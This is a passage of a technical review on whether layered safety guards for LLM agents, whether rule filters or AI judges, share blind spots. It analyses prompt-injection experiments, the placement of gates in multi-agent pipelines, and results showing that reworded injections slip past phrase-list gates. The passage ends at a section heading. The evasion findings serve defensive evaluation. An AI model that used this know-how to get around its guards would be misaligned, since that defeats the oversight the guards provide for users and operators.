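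Knight and Leveson objected to assuming independence in order to claim extreme reliability, such as the US aviation standard of no more than one critical failure in a billion flight hours. They never concluded that redundancy was useless, and their claim was narrower than some critics suggested. In their experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority failed on 0.004% of inputs, about one-seventeenth as often as single programs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli went further, arguing that no experiment could justify the assumption at such levels.

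Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code, if the programs failed independently, they would be expected to share failures on 6 inputs for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. They actually shared failures on 426, 424 and 424. Combining versions still improved reliability on average. Writing a program is a different task from judging a request, but the result is a reason to doubt that AI judges will miss different requests merely because different companies made them.

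### Pairs of antivirus engines

Antivirus engines are closer to guards because they decide whether an input is harmful. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) tested 32 engines on 1,599 malicious programs that a network of decoy computers had collected between February and August 2008. They scanned each program daily for about a month through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many vendors' products. The best engine missed the malware in 0.027% of its scans. When an alarm from either engine counted as a catch, 163 of the 496 possible pairs missed a smaller share.

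In other pairs, adding the second engine didn't help, because it missed everything the better engine missed. Among the six weakest engines, 14 of the 15 pairs still missed more than 10% of checks, while 46 of the 91 pairs among the 14 best engines missed nothing.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, reanalysed the same data without the six weakest engines, because almost any partner would have improved those. None of the remaining 26 engines caught every sample on every day, but 80 of their 325 pairs did. In the fuller *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012), they found that adding a second engine cut the average miss rate about tenfold across most of the pool. Requiring two out of three engines to agree before raising an alarm cut it only about fivefold.

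The gain was uneven because a few samples were much harder than the rest. The ten best engines had no difficulty with at least three-quarters of the samples, but they missed the hardest in at least half of the checks. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts shared misses when difficulty varies like this.

Cukier, Gashi and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013) with samples from August 2012, again excluding engines that missed more than 10% of checks. The best three engines each missed only about one check in 20,000, but fewer pairs of engines had a perfect record than in the earlier data.

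| | Bishop and colleagues | Cukier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the samples | 2008 | 2012 |
| Malware samples | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines analysed | 26 of 32 | 35 of 42 |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | under 24% |
| Most engines to miss one sample on the same day | 14 | 31 |

The last row explains much of the difference. If 31 of 35 engines miss the same sample, that sample alone prevents 465 of the 595 possible pairs from detecting everything, however well they do on the rest. The share of perfect pairs therefore depends heavily on the hardest sample, and is a poor measure of how many of one engine's misses another would catch. A buyer worried about that sample needed one of the four engines that detected it, and adding any number of the others would not have helped.

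The evidence is also weaker than the number of checks suggests. Daily rescans of the 1,599 samples from 2008 produced up to 47,970 checks per engine, and many of the samples were variants of the same malware. Gashi and colleagues could group 1,054 of them into 81 families. VirusTotal also shares samples with the vendors, which helps engines catch files they had missed. None of these studies included harmless files, so they cannot show how many false alarms a second engine adds.

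The daily scans showed that engines can get worse. One engine stopped detecting 586 samples it had previously caught, possibly because its vendor had deleted detection rules that caused false alarms. A second engine can cover such a lapse if it doesn't lapse at the same time. Similarly, a conditional catch rate measured for two guards may become outdated whenever a developer updates either one.

### How far the findings apply to guards

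In the antivirus studies, as in a veto chain, several detectors judge the same input and any of them can raise the alarm. Yang applies the same method to guards, giving several of them the same set of agent actions and recording which actions each one misses. The older experiments also give good reason to expect that guards from different developers will miss some of the same actions, and that the amount of overlap will vary from pair to pair.

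The amount of overlap found in these studies can't be applied directly to guards. The students' programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, while many guards miss 10% of harmful requests or more, so a similar φ would have very different consequences. The antivirus engines also relied on signatures, which describe known malicious files. A vendor can deal with a missed file by writing a signature for it, but a guard has to recognise a harmful request in any wording, and blocking one version may do little against a paraphrase.

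The largest difference from chained guard agents is that neither study involved an attacker who chose inputs that a particular pair of checkers would miss. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and a program's faults do not change in response to the program that checks it. Malware writers do try to evade detection, for example by making each copy of a program look different, but the decoy computers recorded whatever malware was spreading on the internet at the time.

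Someone attacking a chain of guards can search for inputs that all of them miss. An attacker who found one of the 13 or so inputs that defeated both programs in an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs could have submitted it every time.

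## Guard pipelines tested on fixed sets of attacks

The simplest way to test a chain of guards is to run a fixed set of attacks with the guards off and again with them on, then compare the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. A determined attacker would adapt to the guards, but these attacks don't change, so a low rate applies only to the attacks tested. The test can still measure how often a later guard catches what an earlier one missed if researchers record each guard's results as well as the final count.

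### Fifteen catches out of fifteen

Hossain and colleagues tested two designs built from language-model agents. In the chain-of-agents design, a model answers the user and a guard checks the answer for policy violations, signs of an attack and formatting errors. In the coordinator design, an agent reads the request first and either returns a fixed refusal or passes the request to the model. They also tried a simple rule filter. They used two older open models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, and did 200 runs without guards and 200 with them.

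| Design | Successes without guard | Successes with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Coordinator | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chain of agents | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The chain test is the most useful of the three here because the model acts as the upstream guard. When nothing checked the model's answers, 15 of the 50 attacks succeeded. If the same 15 got past the model in the guarded runs, the downstream guard caught all of them.

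The guard caught all 15 attacks that the model missed, but 15 is a small sample. A guard with a true conditional catch rate of 90% would catch all 15 about one time in five. At a true rate of 78%, it would do so about one time in 40, which puts 78% at the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. A guard with that rate would let through 22% of the model's misses, or between 6% and 7% of all attacks at the model's 30% miss rate.

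The interval's lower end of 78% assumes that the trials were independent, but they were not, because the 50 runs used only 15 distinct attacks. The 15 successes probably came from four or five attacks that worked repeatedly. If there were five, and the guard always treats the same attack the same way, the lower end falls to about 48%.

The model itself may also have resisted some attacks in the guarded runs that it fell for earlier, because language models can respond differently to the same prompt. The guard would then get credit for the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues report only totals for each condition, so their results do not show how many attacks the guard stopped and how many the model refused.

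The rule filter's perfect score is easier to explain because its patterns came from the same dataset as the attacks. The researchers conclude from the equal scores that thorough detection matters more than a sophisticated architecture. But each design faced a different subset of the attacks and all three scored 0%, so the results can't be used to rank them. A guard that blocked every query would also have scored 0%, and although the researchers say that harmless queries still worked, they don't give a false refusal rate.

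Whether a pipeline seems to help can even depend on where the test attacks come from. On jailbreaks from sources that its classifiers had trained on, the full three-stage cascade described earlier did worse than LightGBM alone, with an F1 score of 0.91 against 0.97. (F1 combines the share of attacks a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) On jailbreaks from other sources, the cascade did better, with 0.57 against 0.41.

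### Which layer stopped the attack

In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each attack succeeded and, if not, what first stopped it. They are a different team from the one that tested the chain and coordinator designs. In their system, a planner divides the user's question into subtasks, three workers answer them using a tool and a shared memory, and another model combines the answers. An attack succeeds if the final reply contains a harmless marker the researchers chose.

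The team's guard, which they call a gate, compares each sentence of a text with 20 stored attack phrases. A small encoder turns the sentences and phrases into vectors, and the highest cosine similarity between any sentence and any phrase is the risk score. The gate blocks the text if the score is 0.60 or more, forwards only the first two sentences if it is between 0.42 and 0.60, and passes the text unchanged if it is below 0.42.

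The researchers put copies of this gate at six points:

- between the user and the planner
- between the planner and the workers
- on the workers' answers
- on tool results
- on whatever the workers read from memory
- on the combined answers before the final model reads them

An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scores each surviving worker answer for safety.

The researchers first tested a system without gates, running GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. None of the 90 attacks planted in tool results or memory succeeded. Azure's own content filter stopped 54 of them, and the models in the pipeline handled the other 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B handled all 90 with no provider filter, while Qwen3-4B, another small open model, handled 84. The researchers call protection like Azure's "borrowed safety", which a developer may lose by changing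 model or provider.

The same records show that the number of attacks a guard blocks can be a poor measure of the protection it adds. When the researchers added their gates to the GPT-5 system, the gates stopped 32 of the 90 attacks, Azure's filter stopped 22, and the models again handled 36. The gates took over 32 blocks from Azure's filter but prevented no successful attacks, because none had succeeded without them. On Llama, the gates stopped all 90 attacks, but the model had handled them all safely without the gates.

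The gap between attacks blocked and successes prevented was widest for attacks in tool results. The gate on tool results blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models, but only two of those 150 had succeeded without gates, both on Qwen. The perfect block rate shows that the gate recognises these attacks, but how many successes it prevents depends on the other layers. The gate is still a useful safeguard in case the developer switches to a weaker model.

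### Removing the input gate

Without gates, direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, succeeded in 24 of 30 runs on Qwen and 23 of 30 on Llama. With every gate in place, they succeeded in one run on Qwen and three on Llama. The researchers then removed one gate at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Gates in place | Success on Qwen | Success on Llama |
|---|---|---|
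| None | 80% | 77% |
| All | 3% | 10% |
| All except the input gate | 73% | 77% |
| All except any one later gate | 3% | 10% |

Among these studies, this is the closest to a direct test of whether a later guard can make up for an earlier one. Without the input gate, the later gates blocked only three of 30 runs on Qwen and two of 30 on Llama, and attacks succeeded almost as often as with no gates. The later gates used the same scoring rule and phrase list as the input gate, which had blocked 26 of the same attacks on Qwen and 25 on Llama.

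The most likely explanation is that the attack was no longer recognizable when it reached the later gates. A gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, but the later gates receive the planner's subtasks and the workers' answers instead of the user's message. Those subtasks and answers can carry out the attacker's instruction without repeating the wording that the phrase list describes.

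Results from attacks on memory fit this explanation. One type of attack plants false records that the user agreed to something. The memory gate blocked 20 of 30 such attacks on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama, although its rule and threshold were identical. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from text produced earlier in the pipeline. A conditional catch rate measured with one model may therefore not hold after the developer switches models, even if the guard stays the same.

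Tests of the complete system, with all the gates running, provide a second, smaller piece of evidence. Across GPT-5, Qwen and Llama, 18 of the 90 direct injections got past the input gate. The later gates stopped none of these 18. Nine succeeded, eight failed because a model ignored the instruction, and one failed because the AI judge objected.

With only 30 runs, the researchers put the margin of error at up to 18 percentage points either way. That is far too small to explain the jump on the two open models, but large enough to hide other effects. On GPT-5, removing the input gate raised the number of successful attacks only from two to four, which could easily be chance. The researchers also ran the removal test only on direct injections, so it cannot show that later gates are useless against attacks that enter later, such as those planted in tool results, which the input gate never checks.

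The later gates in this experiment therefore helped by covering other entry points, but added almost nothing when they rechecked input from the first one. Six gates on a diagram don't amount to six independent checks on a direct injection, though a developer could easily assume they do.

### The same attack in different words

The researchers also reworded the direct injection to avoid the words on the gates' phrase list while keeping its meaning. With all the gates running, the reworded attack succeeded in 67% of runs on GPT-5, 60% on Qwen and 57% on Llama, compared with 67%, 63% and 57% without them. The six gates stopped two attacks in 90 runs. They share one list, so wording that gets past one gate is likely to get past the rest. The rewording was fixed in advance, and nobody searched for the most effective version.

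Other kinds of guard did better. An AI judge that reads the user's input stopped every reworded attack on Qwen and Llama, though 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. With SmoothLLM, which has a model respond to several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote, between 13% and 20% succeeded. Neither guard reads tool results, where the gates had been strong. The team therefore proposes combining the methods, with a classifier at the input and gates between the agents. This is sensible because the methods have different weaknesses, but the team did not test the combination, so how often the methods miss the same attacks is unknown.

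Some of these guards also made the system less useful. On GPT-5, the number of correct answers to 30 harmless questions fell from 17 with no guard to 12 with either the AI judge or SmoothLLM. A third guard, which blocks text to which a small language model assigns low probability, blocked every input on GPT-5, including all 30 harmless questions. Its attack success rate was therefore zero, which would rank it first if only attack results were reported.

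*ChannelGuard* has a milder version of the problem with the rule filter in the 2025 study. Three of its 20 phrases contain the marker that the test attacks tried to make the models print, and one of those three was the closest match in nearly half of all blocks on Qwen and Llama. To check whether the gates were only recognising the marker, the researchers replaced it with a random string. The gates still blocked 90 of 90 tool and memory attacks on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama, so most of the detection evidently comes from the surrounding text. But the phrases and the attacks both follow well-known published patterns, so the rewording test is a better guide to how the gates would perform on other attacks.

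The AI judge at the end of the pipeline scores each worker's answer five times, and the system keeps an answer if its average score is safe, even if the five scores disagree widely. In the GPT-5 runs, the system kept 354 answers despite such disagreement, and 69 of them came from runs in which the attack succeeded. Rejecting all such answers would remove those 69 but also up to 285 others, most of them safe.

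### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured several defences separately and then together, so their results can be used to check whether the defences' effects multiply. In their system for analysing financial documents, an orchestrator assigns work to five specialist agents, one of which checks the results against regulations. They wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 routes into the system, 700 in all, tried them on three models from 2024, and reported the highest success rate for each route.

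The first of their four defences attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents. The second is a sanitiser that screens text entering or leaving an agent. The third limits each agent to the tools its job requires, and the fourth looks for unusual patterns in the messages. The first three can block something directly, but the fourth runs alongside the system as a monitor, so the arrangement is not strictly a veto chain.

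Paul and Nandy report that the four together reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their figures for the separate categories average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, and they don't explain the difference.

The last column of the table below is calculated from their results. It gives the success rate we would expect if each defence removed the same fraction of attacks whether or not the others were present. For attacks through tool outputs, used alone, the sanitiser left 22% of the original successes, tool limits left 79%, the pattern detector left 88%, and signatures had no effect. Multiplying the original 43% success rate by those fractions gives about 6.6%.

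| Route of attack | Prompt instructions only | Best single defence | All four | Expected if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

Together, the defences did somewhat better than multiplication predicts on the first three routes, but worse on the fourth. Signatures, the sanitiser and tool limits each stopped a fair share of attacks on the orchestrator when used alone, and together they should have stopped about 71% of the attacks that reached them. When added to the pattern detector, they stopped only about 24% of the attacks it missed, apparently because the detector would have caught most of the attacks they stopped when used alone.

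Only 150 attacks targeted the orchestrator, so the gap between 1.3% and 3.4% is about three attacks, and the better-than-expected results on the other routes rest on differences nearly as small. The table suggests that overlap varies with the type of attack, as Littlewood and Strigini warned buyers of intrusion detectors, but the numbers are too small to establish how much.

Signatures reduced successful attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, a 91% reduction that deserves some caution. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already accepted a planted instruction can still sign its messages correctly. The record of origin may help identify such messages, but signatures alone seem unlikely to produce so large a reduction.

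The way the researchers prepared their attacks also favours the added defences. When an early version of an attack failed, they revised it to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, but they did not revise attacks to get past the four new defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may do better. The sanitiser alone wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text, and the researchers do not report this rate for the full set of defences.

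### Recording every guard's verdict

A pipeline normally stops work on a request at the first block, which saves money but removes much of the evidence about overlap between guards. In the GPT-5 runs that Hossain, Nipu and colleagues used to compare sets of gates, the input gate blocked 23% of attacks, the gate on tool results blocked 33%, and the two together blocked 57%, about the sum of the separate rates. The two gates could hardly have blocked the same request, because nothing reached the tool gate once the input gate had blocked it. The gates may also catch entirely different attacks, since some arrive through the user and some through the tool, but the combined rate can't show whether they do.

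A record of which guard blocked each request first is enough to calculate one conditional catch rate, the share of the upstream guard's misses that the downstream guard blocks. If the upstream guard blocks 170 of 200 harmful requests and the downstream guard blocks 12 of the remaining 30, that rate is 40%. The record does not show how many of the other 170 the downstream guard would have blocked, so two very different downstream guards could produce the same result.

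One downstream guard might have blocked 160 of the 170 requests that the upstream guard blocked. This is a strong guard, though it tends to miss the same requests as its partner (miss correlation φ = 0.56). If the upstream guard failed or was weakened by an update, the downstream guard would still stop 172 of the 200 requests. Another might have blocked only 20 of the 170. On its own it would stop just 32 of the 200, even though its φ of −0.28 suggests useful diversity. The removal test on Qwen and Llama found later gates of roughly this second kind, at least against direct injections, which could not be seen in the ordinary record of first blocks.

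To tell such guards apart, a tester has to turn off blocking during the test and have every guard judge every request. For an output guard, the tester has to let the model answer requests that the input guard would have refused, and save the answers. The tester should mark the model's own refusals separately so that they don't count as catches. If a guard shortens or rewrites text, as the gates in *ChannelGuard* sometimes do, the tester needs both the original and the changed text. Agents have to be tested in an isolated environment, where an action that should have been blocked can't do any damage.

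The same record for harmless requests would show how much the guards' false refusals overlap. Without it, a tester can't tell whether a second guard catches more attacks because it recognises them better or because it refuses more requests of every kind.

The test also has to include enough distinct attacks that the upstream guard misses, because that number limits precision, not the total number of attacks run. To support a claim that the downstream guard catches at least 90% of those misses, by the same standard that gave 78% for the chain test, it would have to catch all of about 35 misses. If the upstream guard misses one attack in ten, the tester needs about 350 distinct attacks to get that many. At the same miss rate, supporting a claim of 99% would take roughly 3,700 distinct attacks.

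## Do rule filters and AI judges miss the same agent actions?

Yang gave the same 1,119 proposed agent actions to a rule layer and four AI judges and recorded every verdict. A second judge typically caught about half of the harmful actions that a first judge missed. The rule layer caught more than four-fifths of them, although three of the four judges were more accurate than the rules when each was used alone.

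### The actions and the guards

The actions are commands and tool calls that an agent might propose, and the worst would destroy data or expose passwords. The correct verdict is "block" for 560, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180. Yang counted misses among the 560 and false alarms among the 379. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The rule layer comes from AgentTrust, the interception system mentioned earlier, which Yang also developed. Nobody adapted the actions to get past these guards.

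Each guard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A warning counts as a miss because the action still runs. A request for review is harder to classify, so Yang reports a lenient count that treats it as a catch and a strict count that treats it as a miss.

The actions come from three collections. AgentTrust's developers tuned the rules on the first, which has 300 actions. They wrote the second, which has 630, after releasing a version of the rules, but then added rules to fill gaps it exposed. Only the third, with 189 actions in areas such as cloud services and databases, lies outside what the rules cover. The rule layer therefore had an advantage on most of the test.

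Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges because many of the descriptions name the threat. Under the strict count, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek missed seven of the third collection's 87 harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them.

### What a second guard catches

Under the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about six actions (1.1% of the 560), but both missed 29 (5.2%). Opus therefore caught 30 of Haiku's 59 misses (51%), compared with the 89% that independence predicts.

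The rule layer alone missed 75 harmful actions (13.4%), slightly more than Opus did. But it caught 50 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed (85%). Only seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and Opus, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. A pair's protection can be measured in multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent guards that would protect equally well. Haiku and Opus together are equivalent to 1.32 layers, and the rule layer and Opus to 2.06.

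The next table shows how many of Opus's misses each of the other guards would have caught if Opus came first in the chain. The figures are calculated from Yang's counts of single and joint misses.

| Second guard | Harmful actions it missed alone (lenient / strict) | Opus's misses caught, lenient | Opus's misses caught, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 / 78 | 52 of 59 (88%) | 54 of 61 (89%) |
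| GPT-5.5 | 8 / 55 | 53 of 59 (90%) | 34 of 61 (56%) |
| Haiku | 59 / 76 | 30 of 59 (51%) | 26 of 61 (43%) |
| Sonnet | 95 / 107 | 10 of 59 (17%) | 8 of 61 (13%) |

Sonnet caught more than four-fifths of all harmful actions but fewer than a fifth of those Opus missed. GPT-5.5 often asked for a review instead of blocking, so it looks as useful as the rule layer under the lenient count but much less useful under the strict one.

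Across all the pairs, the judges' misses again correlated with each other but hardly at all with the rule layer's. Under the strict count, the miss correlation φ ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and each pair was worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers. For the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge, φ ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and each pair was worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers.

The drawback of mixing the two types is that their false alarms hardly overlap either, so a chain raises nearly as many as both types combined. On the 246 harmless actions in the second and third collections, the rule layer raised 17 false alarms, and each of the four judges flagged at most one of those same 17 actions.

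### What a fourth guard adds

Yang also measured what each guard would add to a chain that already had three judges. Under the strict count, the four possible trios of judges missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 harmful actions, or 98 in total. Adding the rule layer to each trio caught 86 of the 98, while adding the fourth judge instead caught 22.

These totals count some actions several times, because an action that all four judges missed is on every trio's list. There were 19 such actions, and the rule layer caught 17 of them. With each action counted once, the rule layer caught 35 actions rather than 86, but that was still 85% of the 41 actions that at least three judges missed.

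The rule layer's lead is much narrower under the lenient count, at 31 catches to 21. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5.5, whose requests for review count as catches under this measure. Each of the three trios that include it missed only five actions. In each case, the remaining judge caught none of the five, and the rule layer caught three.

The extra rules for cloud services added nothing to any trio. In Yang's records, almost all of the improvement in the rule layer's accuracy was in the third collection, where the new rules caught 15 more harmful actions under the strict count, but all four judges had already caught those 15. The new rules also caught two more actions in the second collection, which every trio had already caught.

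The improvement in accuracy was real, because the new rules were written without using the third collection. But the rules covered actions that the judges caught easily, and they made the rule layer look less independent. On the third collection, the combined value of the rule layer and Haiku fell from 1.76 to 1.56 layers, although the pair missed the same seven actions as before. A developer who wants new rules to strengthen the chain would do better to start with the actions that the judges missed.

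### Where the rule layer's advantage shrinks

The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the first two collections, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third. A guard that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are independent. In the first collection, every judge caught all the harmful actions that the rule layer missed. The rules were tuned on that collection, so a developer who tested the chain only there would have concluded that it caught every harmful action.

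The third collection is also too small to confirm that a judge's misses are more independent of the rule layer's than of another judge's. The estimates suggest they are, but their margins of error overlap. The difference is clear only when Yang combines all three collections, but AgentTrust's developers had adjusted the rules to fit the two larger ones.

Yang also ran the rule layer and three Anthropic judges on another team's test set of risky command-line scripts. Of the 558 scripts that all three judges assessed, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407 under the strict count. On a scale where 0 means the misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rule layer paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19.

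The rule layer was still the better addition to the best judge, but its misses were only about halfway to being independent of the judge's. It caught only 127 scripts in total, so it could have caught at most 38% of the 336 that the best judge missed. The catch rates are low partly because Yang counted warnings as misses.

Finding no correlation between the rule layer and the judges does not prove that they are independent, so Yang tested for independence separately. The test compared the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed with the odds that it misses an action the rule layer caught. If the judge and the rule layer were independent, the two odds would be equal. Yang decided in advance to accept independence only if the data showed that neither was more than twice the other.

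None of the four pairs met that standard. Three had too little data to meet it even if the two odds had been exactly equal. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.30, but Yang rejected that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though their misses clearly overlap.

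### Reviews and substituted models

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review, while Haiku sent 17, Sonnet 12, the rule layer three and Opus two. Yang lists five conclusions that depend on how those reviews are scored.

| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
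| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge significantly outperformed two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 caught after the other three judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, although some are only differences of degree. In the last row, for example, GPT-5.5's advantage over pairs of Anthropic judges shrinks by about half. Still, counting reviews as catches favours GPT-5.5 in all five cases, and a reader who saw only those lenient results would conclude that it was by far the best judge and unusually independent.

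Which count is right depends on what happens after the guard asks for a review. If the system holds the action until a competent person has checked it, the lenient count is reasonable. If nobody is available and the action goes ahead, the guard has not stopped it. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study cannot show which applies. Developers can find out for their own system by checking how it handles review requests.

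Yang requested Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but the model service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name in the call record. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the third collection but only 32% in the first, so comparing "Opus" results across the collections partly means comparing two different models.

Yang had planned to use only the version that answered most of the batches. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the verdicts and analysed the two versions separately. The rule layer's φ was close to zero with both versions (0.05 with Opus 5 and −0.07 with Opus 4.8), so the substitution does not explain the main result. There is no record of which version of GPT-5.5 produced its verdicts, so a similar substitution there would have gone unnoticed.

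When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Anthropic models, accuracy changed far more than overlap. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions under the lenient count, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the earlier test. But under the strict count, pairs of judges were still equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge was equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18. The difference between the two kinds of pair is therefore better supported than any single judge's miss rate.

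### Judges from different companies

Yang tested whether judges from different companies are more independent, using the DeepSeek judge on the 431 harmful actions in the second and third collections. The DeepSeek judge paired with any of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers under the strict count, about the same as two Anthropic judges. Its φ was 0.50 with GPT-5.5, which comes from a third company, but only 0.06 with the rule layer, and that pair counted as 1.83 layers.

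Studies of other tasks give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas if their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one pair in 1,000.

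The average φ between two of Kohli's judges was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges, converts this into an effective number of independent votes, which is about 2.2 for the panel of nine. This number measures the information in a vote, so it is not the same as Yang's equivalent layers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.46.

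More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from three companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from a general test set, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but the average correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.56. A second judge would have corrected only 36% of the first one's errors on that set, and 28% on 300 pairs from a safety test set.

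The same study found much less overlap between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open models, with an average φ of 0.07 on the general set. The small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs. At these error rates, a small model would correct roughly 57% of a leading model's errors, compared with 46% for another leading model. The small model would also dispute many correct choices, so it could block a lot of harmless work if it were used as a guard with a veto.

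*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

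The leaderboard percentages don't apply directly to guards. A guard can be wrong about a harmful action only by allowing it, so two guards that both miss it always "agree". Kim and colleagues also start from questions that both models got wrong, whereas a developer needs to know how often both guards are wrong. Their results do show that models from different companies tend to give the same wrong answers, and that more accurate models do so more often.

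*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers did not establish why, and their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

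They also found that judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% right against 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An output guard may therefore be least likely to catch mistakes that it would have made itself.

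### Guards with the same base model or training data

Developers often build several guards from one base model or train them on the same examples, and both practices could give the guards the same blind spots. Most of the evidence comes from models doing other tasks, and the effect varies:

- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim trained two judges from one Qwen model in the same way, changing only the random seed. Their φ was between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.
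- *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between their errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.
- In Kohli's panel, φ was only about 0.05 higher for two models from the same family, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.
- Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and sharing a company raised it by about 7 more.

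A common origin thus seems to increase overlap, but much remains when the origins differ. Company names can also be a poor guide to a model's origin. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) directly tested the effect of using one model as both writer and checker. It had models check their own and each other's answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. This is a reason not to use the same model as both the assistant and its output guard, although accepting a wrong medical answer is a different failure from accepting a harmful reply.

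There is little direct evidence on guards. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured two probes that read the same model and learned from the same examples. Their φ correlation of 0.65 was the highest of any pair in the study, but only 0.03 above what the researchers expected if the probes themselves shared no weakness. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes attacks designed to fool one of four classifiers. The other three disagreed strongly with the fooled classifier, and belonging to the same family made no clear difference. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that family is irrelevant.

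Guards from different makers can also share a severe weakness. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, a separate team, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested seven guard models on Chinese questions and answers. In one group of 746 unsafe answers, the harmful message was hidden in the arrangement of the text, and no guard caught more than 13.8% of them. The researchers don't report joint misses, but even if two guards never caught the same answer, together they would catch less than 28%, so any pair must miss at least 72% of that group. The guards' weaknesses differed more for other kinds of disguise.

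### Hard cases or shared flaws

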